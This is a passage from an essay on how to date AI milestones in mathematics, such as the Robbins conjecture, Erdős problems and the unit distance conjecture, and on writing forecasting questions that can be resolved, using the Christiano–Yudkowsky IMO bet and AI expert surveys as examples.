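The table adds Aletheia's solution to Erdős problem 1051, from Google DeepMind's audit, because it came before problem 728.

| Candidate | Type of system | Human help | Importance of the problem | Known precursors | Date of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EQP, Robbins conjecture | Special program | Search rules and an easier target | Well known in logic, open for about 60 years | SAM; four-colour theorem | Found in October 1996 |
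| FunSearch, cap sets | Language model in a search program | Scorer and most of the program | New record on a well-studied problem | Earlier record of 496 | Published in December 2023 |
| AlphaEvolve, 67 problems | Language model in a search program | Set-up of each problem | Mostly small improvements | FunSearch | Results by late May 2025 |
| Aletheia, Erdős 1051 | Research agent built on a general model | Problem statement | Minor | No earlier solution found | Run in December 2025, public in January 2026 |
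| GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, Erdős 728 | General model and a Lean prover | Feedback on the question's meaning | Minor | Pomerance, 2015 | 4 to 6 January 2026 |
| OpenAI model, unit distance | General model | Choice of problem, later editing | Among the best known in discrete geometry | Published number theory | Public on 20 May 2026, probably found by 9 May |
| OpenAI agents, Navier–Stokes | General model run as many agents | Direction of the search | Millennium problem | Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa | Found by 5 September 2026 |
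| Claude and Alpöge, Riemann hypothesis | General model | Months of expert guidance | The most famous in mathematics | Mostly untraced | Public on 20 November 2026 |

### Four standards and their dates

If any open problem and any program count, SAM's contribution to a solution in the 1960s predates the usual answer, EQP in October 1996. EQP was still the first program to prove a *well-known* conjecture *without a person steering the search*. Both qualifiers are fair because they describe real differences from SAM.

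If the milestone is "a new mathematical result found with a language model," FunSearch reached it in December 2023. This definition allows a great deal of human help and partial solutions, but it requires a new mathematical fact. That rules out GPT-f, an OpenAI model that found shorter proofs of known theorems in 2020.

The first autonomous solution by a general-purpose model is best dated to a range, December 2025 to May 2026, depending on which systems count as general-purpose and how much help people may give. The December date holds if Aletheia counts as general-purpose, although Google DeepMind had built extra machinery around its model, including a checker. Sothanaphan calls problem 728 the first Erdős problem that AI solved autonomously, which gives January 2026 if people may give feedback on the wording. If people may supply only the problem, a strong candidate is Erdős problem 1196,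 about sets of whole numbers in which none divides another. Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) reports that Price gave GPT-5.4 Pro the bare statement and got a proof of less than a page. But Price usually had fresh chats check each answer, so we would need the full record to know how much happened after that first prompt. The latest date, May 2026, is that of the unit distance proof, which the model wrote in one go.

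The remaining standard is that experts rank the result with the best human work. Tim Gowers wrote in the companion paper that if a person had submitted the unit distance proof to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the most selective journals in the field, he would have recommended acceptance "without any hesitation". He added that no previous AI-generated proof had "come close to that". A claim to be first needs both statements, because it also requires that no earlier AI proof met the standard. By this standard, AI first solved an open problem no later than 20 May 2026.

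Gowers was giving a quick opinion and said he lacked the background in algebraic number theory to assess the paper in detail. But Jacob Tsimerman, a number theorist who had briefly tried to build such a counterexample and failed, would also have accepted the paper for any journal. Tsimerman announced a move to OpenAI two months later, so it helps that others agreed. Noga Alon, a leading expert on this kind of problem, called the solution "an outstanding achievement".

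Some of the nine were less impressed by how hard the proof had been to find. Wood believes that a group with their combined expertise would have found a counterexample in about the same time if anyone had asked them to look for one. Bloom was less surprised after learning that the result was a counterexample that generalised Erdős's own construction. Gowers was relieved by the same news, because a proof of the conjecture would probably have needed a major new idea.

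Gowers suggests measuring the difficulty of a proof as roughly 2^k + t, where k is the length in bits of the shortest hint that would let an expert reconstruct it, and t is the time the expert would then need. An expert without the hint could try all 2^k possibilities. Gowers argues that "look for a counterexample" should count as more than one bit because it was so surprising. If experts gave the conjecture a 10% chance of being false, the hint would carry about 3.3 bits. He still suspects that the hints needed for this proof are fairly short in total, and that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's celebrated proof about a related problem of Erdős's would need much longer ones. He calls this wild speculation, and nobody has measured either proof.

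So the unit distance result meets a standard based on what a top journal would publish, but perhaps not one based on the depth of new ideas. The Riemann hypothesis is the obvious candidate for the second standard. Tao said in March 2026 that proving it would need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). Alpöge's proof may well contain one or the other, but mathematicians will need some time to find out.

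### Disagreements about facts and about standards

If both sides would still disagree after seeing every log and the results of a perfect literature search, they are arguing about the standard.

Some questions about priority are factual, such as whether problem 728 has an older solution and when OpenAI's model found the unit distance proof. The Riemann hypothesis raises another. Hours after Alpöge's release, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil announced a draft proof of more than 900 pages, which Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI and shared with other mathematicians months earlier. Torres reports that readers using AI models soon found problems in it. If the draft still turns out to be essentially correct, a person solved the problem first, and Alpöge and Claude have the first *published* proof.

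Nobody can determine from a log whether EQP counts as AI, or whether a new record on cap sets or a proof that no person understands counts as solving a problem. Someone who thinks a solution has to explain why a theorem is true can accept every check of the Riemann proof and still consider the problem only half solved.

Disagreements about autonomy are often partly about facts and partly about definitions. People can agree on what Barreto and Price typed and still disagree about whether it counts as help. With the Riemann hypothesis, the facts are also incomplete, because the public has only a short account of months of work.

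A paper's byline is poor evidence of whether a person or an AI did the work. According to *Transformation*, OpenAI has signed its recent mathematical papers as a company, Anthropic has listed Claude as an author, and Google DeepMind still names its researchers. These are company policies, so the same division of labour would produce different bylines at different companies. For the unit distance problem, Gowers thinks no person should get credit for the solution itself, even though the model used difficult mathematics that people created.

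### A model entry

An entry in a timeline should commit itself to one standard. This one uses an autonomous solution, by a general-purpose model, that experts rank with the best human work:

By 20 May 2026, an internal, general-purpose OpenAI model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a prominent open mathematical problem, with no human help beyond the choice of problem. Outside mathematicians had checked the proof when OpenAI announced it, and at least two leading mathematicians judged it worthy of a top journal. The closest precursors are EQP's proof of the Robbins conjecture in 1996 and GPT-5.2 Pro's solution to Erdős problem 728 in January 2026. However, EQP was a special-purpose program, and problem 728 is much less important. The new proof's methods build on work by Ellenberg and Venkatesh, Golod and Shafarevich, and Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna. The model probably found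 the proof by 9 May, but the exact date is not public, and an unreleased system may have met the same standard earlier.

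## Keeping timelines and scoring forecasts when dates are disputed

Most published timelines of AI give a year and a sentence for each entry, and the years often differ between timelines. Few include the standard used to choose each date.

*Artificial Intelligence Timeline*, a wiki page that runs from Aristotle to June 2020, has three entries for the Logic Theorist, an early program that proved theorems in logic. They cover its introduction in December 1955, its creation in 1955–1956 and its presentation at a conference in 1956. These dates belong to different events, so they don't conflict, but the page gives no guidance on which one to use.

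Other repeated entries look like mistakes. A network's score of 99.46% on German traffic signs, against 99.22% for people, appears under both 2011 and 2017, in almost identical words but with different sources. Entries for 2011 and 2018 both report that a program called BioMind outperformed radiologists on breast cancer scans, and both cite the same book.

Copying probably explains many such errors. The page cites one Forbes article 57 times and one history on the AITopics site 62 times, so a mistake in either could easily end up in the timeline. A second timeline based on the same source would repeat the mistake and seem to confirm it, so agreement between timelines is good evidence only if their editors used different sources.

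Publicity also affects which events the page lists. It has two entries for Furby, a talking toy, but none for Seppo Linnainmaa or Paul Werbos, who have strong claims to credit for backpropagation. It records that no driverless car finished a 150-mile desert race in 2004, but lists few other failed attempts. Without more of them, a reader can't tell whether a famous success was the first good system or the first one that somebody advertised.

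AI Impacts dates some of the same milestones, and the two disagree for a different reason each time.

| Milestone | *Artificial Intelligence Timeline* | AI Impacts | Source of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draughts program | 1952, by Arthur Samuel | 1951, by Christopher Strachey | A missed precursor |
| Draughts champion | 1995 | 1994 | A factual error |
| Mastery of Go | March 2016, win over Lee Sedol | 2017, superhuman play | Different standards |

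Strachey's checkers program first ran on 30 July 1951, so Samuel's was not the first. The 1995 entry lists Chinook as defeating Marion Tinsley in a series of matches, but Chinook took the title in 1994 without beating him. For Go, both dates are defensible, and a reader could immediately reconcile them if each came with the standard used to choose it.

An editor can prevent most of these problems by using separate columns for the standard, the type of event and a first-hand source. It also helps to keep replaced dates visible, with the reason for each change, and to give failed attempts their own rows.

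### How wording moves a forecast

Forecasts have the same weakness as timelines, since small differences in a question can move the answer by decades. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in the autumn of 2023. It asked some of them when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same about every *occupation*. It told both groups to consider what would be feasible, not what employers would adopt.

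| | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 1,714 | 774 |
| 10% chance by | 2027 | 2037 |
| 50% chance by | 2047 | 2116 |
| 50% chance by, in the 2022 survey | 2060 | 2164 |

In the 2023 survey, the date for occupations is 69 years later than the date for tasks. This is odd because an occupation seems to be a set of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a similar gap in the 2016 survey, where the 50% date was 2061 for tasks and about 2138, or 122 years away, for occupations.

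Grace and colleagues don't know the cause, but they point to several differences between the questions. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and after people had named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a hard case may have led them to give later dates. Some may have considered physical work when asked about occupations but not when asked about tasks, or answered about adoption despite being told not to.

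The forecasts also depended on how the question was asked. Half the respondents gave the year by which they expected a 10%, 50% or 90% chance, and half gave the chance for fixed years. For the question about tasks, the 50% point was 17 years away in the first format and 34 in the second. Grace and colleagues weighted the formats equally, so the 2047 date depends partly on that choice. The 17-year gap between formats is larger than the 13 years by which the combined forecast moved over a year that included the launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

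The survey's dates of 2047 and 2116 are now too outdated to plan around. The same survey gave AI a 50% chance of proving theorems publishable in top mathematics journals within 22 years, and of solving a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem within 27 years. AI did both in 2026, about 19 and 24 years ahead of those dates. The survey counted a task as feasible once a leading laboratory could do it within a year if it chose to, so by that definition both tasks became feasible even earlier. A 50% forecast allows for early success, so neither result alone refutes it.

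In the more recent *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, from early 2026, Ajeya Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI would do all AI research, including coming up with the ideas, by the end of that year. She thought this much more likely within three to five years. Her forecast is one person's estimate for one occupation, so it can't simply replace the survey's dates.

### A bet on the Mathematical Olympiad

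Even a forecast about a single contest can be hard to score. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) gives school students six problems, worth seven points each, over two 4.5-hour sessions. About 8% of contestants win gold.

In November 2021 Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two AI safety researchers with different views of how AI progress would unfold, compared forecasts for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Christiano set out the terms in February 2022, in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. The question was whether, in any year from 2022 to 2025, an AI built before that year's IMO would be able to win gold "under time controls etc. of grand challenge", a reference to the IMO Grand Challenge, an existing competition for AI systems. Christiano put the probability below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%.

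Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a question on a prediction site, preserves the original wording of the forecasts. Yudkowsky noticed that the Grand Challenge required developers to release their system as open source before the contest. He called this a "foolish little real-world obstacle" that could make a forecast false even if the capability existed, so he restated his forecast as more than 16% for "the technical capability existing by end of 2025". Christiano also gave a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem, and set a rule for choosing that problem to avoid an argument afterwards. He would use problem 6 by default, but would use problem 3 if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics.

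The two men staked credibility instead of money. If p and q are the probabilities that two forecasters gave to what happened, the first gains log₂(p/q) bits of credit over the second. Treating the forecasts as exactly 16% and 8% gives

gold: log₂(0.16/0.08) = 1 bit to Yudkowsky

no gold: log₂(0.92/0.84) ≈ 0.13 bits to Christiano

One bit means someone who had trusted both equally should now trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano. Christiano later agreed that this was too strong to give as advice, because neither had thought carefully about the question.

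### The July 2025 results

OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced gold-medal scores on the International Math Olympiad two days apart. Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei on OpenAI's terms in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*. Luong and Lockhart (2025) give Google DeepMind's terms in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*.

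| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 19 July 2025 | 21 July 2025 |
| Score | 35 out of 42, five problems solved | 35 out of 42, five problems solved |
| Graders | Three former IMO medallists | IMO coordinators, by the students' criteria |
| Time | Two sessions of 4.5 hours | Within the 4.5-hour limit |
| Help disclosed | No tools or internet | Extra training, general hints and a collection of good solutions to other problems |
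| Open to the public | No | No |

The score was the lowest that earned gold. Scientific American reports that 26 of the 630 students did better.

On Christiano's terms, Google DeepMind's result should count as a gold medal, even if one objects to OpenAI's choice of graders. But the contest's president, Gregor Dolinar, said that the IMO could not validate the methods, the amount of computation or whether people had helped. The public therefore has only the companies' word that each system existed before the contest and worked without human help.

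The terms also didn't say how much help was allowed. In *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator*, one of the contest's graders asked to see the exact prompts, because a small addition could make a problem much easier. If the prompt for problem 4 contained the number 6, the grader would call it cheating. The only help Google DeepMind disclosed was general advice, which seems much less serious, but a strict judge could still object.

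The mathematician Emily Riehl raised another objection in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*. Models often write several solutions and submit the one they rate highest, which Riehl compared to students working separately and handing in the best answer. The bet didn't forbid this. The open-source rule is the hardest issue to settle, because Christiano's "etc." might include it and neither system met it. But Yudkowsky had rejected the rule in advance, so deciding the bet on it would be odd. Readers of Christiano's post also disagreed about the result. One thought it didn't strictly count but came close to a win for Yudkowsky, while another thought it met the "technical capability" wording.

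The dispute makes little difference to the score. A judge who is 90% sure that the result counts could award Yudkowsky 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 0.13, or about 0.89 bits. It matters more that both men had thought gold unlikely. Someone who had given gold a 60% chance would have scored 1.9 bits more than Yudkowsky.

Luck also affected when AI first won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. Five of the 2025 problems were rated 25 or lower, which had happened only once before since 2000. The sixth was rated 50, and neither company's model solved it. A year earlier, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof had solved a problem rated 40, harder than any the gold-winning models solved in 2025, but the company's combined systems won only silver. They took two to three days, and people had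 to translate the problems into formal language.

Christiano had foreseen this in 2022, when he wrote that with four contests to choose from, one would probably have easy problems. The 2025 result did not count against his separate forecast about the hardest problem, because under his rule that was problem 6.

### One contest under other rules

Other people bet on the same contest under different rules. Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad (IMO) 2025?* required human time limits and a reliable report within a month. It accepted proofs in ordinary or formal language. Both July results seem to meet those terms. In *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, the bettor waived the open-source rule and named a person to settle any dispute.

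A market on Struct's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025* named the Grand Challenge and a separate AI mathematics prize as its sources. The last trades shown there priced "No" at 99.9 cents on the dollar, even though news outlets had reported two gold-medal scores. The traders were apparently betting that neither organisation would declare a winner, not that AI couldn't win gold.

Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal on it?* excluded both July systems. The question's creator argued that no public model came close, but would have accepted a prompting method that someone could have devised without knowing the solutions. Public models' reported results depend on the number of attempts. Riehl says that no public model in one independent test produced a completely correct solution, while Epoch AI credits Gemini 2.5 Pro with solving one problem in its best of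 four attempts. Epoch AI also mentions a professor who claims to have got a full gold-medal performance from that model by adding software around it. If the claim is right, a public model had the capability before the contest and lacked only the elicitation needed to show it.

### Cotra's forecast for 2026

A forecast about a number is easier to check. On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted the longest time horizon, at a 50% success rate, that METR would measure on software tasks by the end of the year. Cotra's median guess was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours.

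In February, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. That was only half the median guess of 24 hours, but Cotra already called the forecast much too conservative. Growth from 5 hours to 24 takes 2.3 doublings, and 1.3 of them had happened by February. With ten months left, METR's long-run doubling time of 196 days would give about 35 hours by the end of the year, and the shorter recent doubling time of 131 days would give about 60.

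The 12-hour figure was very uncertain, but Cotra had other evidence. The test set had 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once. Cotra raised the guess for the end of 2026 to more than 100 hours.

Cotra had forecast specific numbers in January, so the error was plain within weeks. A forecast of only "rapid progress in software" would have looked like a success in February. Even with numbers, the final score may still be unclear, because the original tasks could not reliably measure more than 16 hours. By November, METR had used longer tasks to estimate the best models' time horizon at about a working week. If that means 40 hours, the result is at the top of the January range and well below the revised guess. But METR had changed the tasks, and Cotra had doubted in advance that anyone could measure such horizons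 well.

### Do sceptics move the standard?

After the Olympiad results, several mathematicians said that contest problems are not research. Riehl quotes Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who recalled arriving at Cambridge with a gold medal and being "in no position to help any of the research mathematicians there". People who expect rapid progress often complain that sceptics choose a harder test whenever a machine passes the last one, so nothing could ever change their minds.

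The complaint is fair if the person who now dismisses the test also proposed it and promised to accept the result. It is much weaker against "sceptics" as a group, because different people may have proposed the test and dismissed it.

People usually reply that the old test was a poor proxy. Among students, a gold medal is good evidence of broad mathematical talent, but a machine may win one in other ways. In 2022 a commenter on Christiano's post, who had helped choose problems for a similar contest, thought programs could already solve most Olympiad geometry by algebra once someone had translated the problems. Christiano also expected medals to be a noisier sign of ability in machines than in people. They gave these reasons three years before the result, so the reasons were not excuses made up afterwards.

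A reason for rejecting a test may still be right even if people give it only after a system has passed. Deep Blue's victory, for example, taught people something about chess as well as about computers. But anyone who drops a test should say what would count instead. In July 2025, in a comment that Willison reposted, the mathematician Daniel Litt asked whether an AI-generated proof of the Riemann hypothesis was clearly on the horizon and answered, "Obviously not." Sixteen months later, Levent Alpöge released such a proof, which he had produced with Claude.

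Litt's remark can't be scored as a forecast of when such a proof would arrive, because he gave no probability or date. He had allowed that the obstacles to AI research might fall soon, or might already have fallen. He was also writing about *autonomous* research, and Alpöge guided Claude for months. That distinction is legitimate because Litt drew it beforehand, and it would be weaker coming from someone who first thought of it in November 2026.

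People who claim that artificial general intelligence has already arrived can make the opposite mistake, by choosing a lenient standard after seeing what the models can do. If the standard is passing for a person in a short conversation, the date is 2025. If machines must do every task better and more cheaply than people, as in the 2023 survey, one ordinary task they can't do refutes the claim. When Epoch AI tried six leading models on its own work in 2026, none met the standard it expects of an employee. Supporters and critics could accept all this evidence and still disagree about whether general intelligence has arrived.

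### Rules for a question that can be resolved

These disputes suggest what a forecasting question should settle before anyone gives a probability:

1. **The test.** Name the tasks and the version, and say what happens if the test changes or becomes too easy to measure progress.
2. **The threshold.** Give a number, and say whether it applies to one attempt, an average or the best of several.
3. **Permitted help.** List the hints, tools, computation and translation that people may provide, and require the developer to publish the prompts.
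4. **The event.** Choose between the successful run, its announcement and public release. If the run counts, allow extra time for the evidence to appear.
5. **Unreleased systems.** Say whether they count, and who has to check them.
6. **Precursors.** Decide whether an earlier system that met the standard changes the answer, and set a date after which new discoveries no longer reopen the question. For an open problem, say whether an older published solution disqualifies the result.
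7. **The judge.** Name someone who has agreed to rule, and a substitute.

The rule about timing would have helped Manifold's traders. Before the 2025 contest, they argued over whether a new model could qualify by winning gold on the 2024 problems if it had never seen them. Christiano had to explain that the system must exist before the contest it is tested on.

With these rules, the Olympiad question could have read as follows:

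*Will an AI system, completed before the first day of the 2022, 2023, 2024 or 2025 IMO, reach that year's gold-medal score under the students' time limits? It must submit one answer to each problem. People may give it general instructions and reference material prepared before the contest, but no help after seeing the problems. Private systems count if IMO coordinators grade the answers and the developer publishes the answers and prompts by 31 March 2026. The system need not be the first to reach the standard. A named judge will rule by 30 April 2026, and later evidence will not change the score.*

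Under this wording, Riehl's objection would not affect the ruling, because the system may write many drafts as long as it submits only one answer. Google DeepMind would be allowed its hints but would have to publish them. OpenAI's result would not count without official grading, even if every proof was correct. A forecaster who disliked that condition could have objected in 2022, before knowing whom it would favour.
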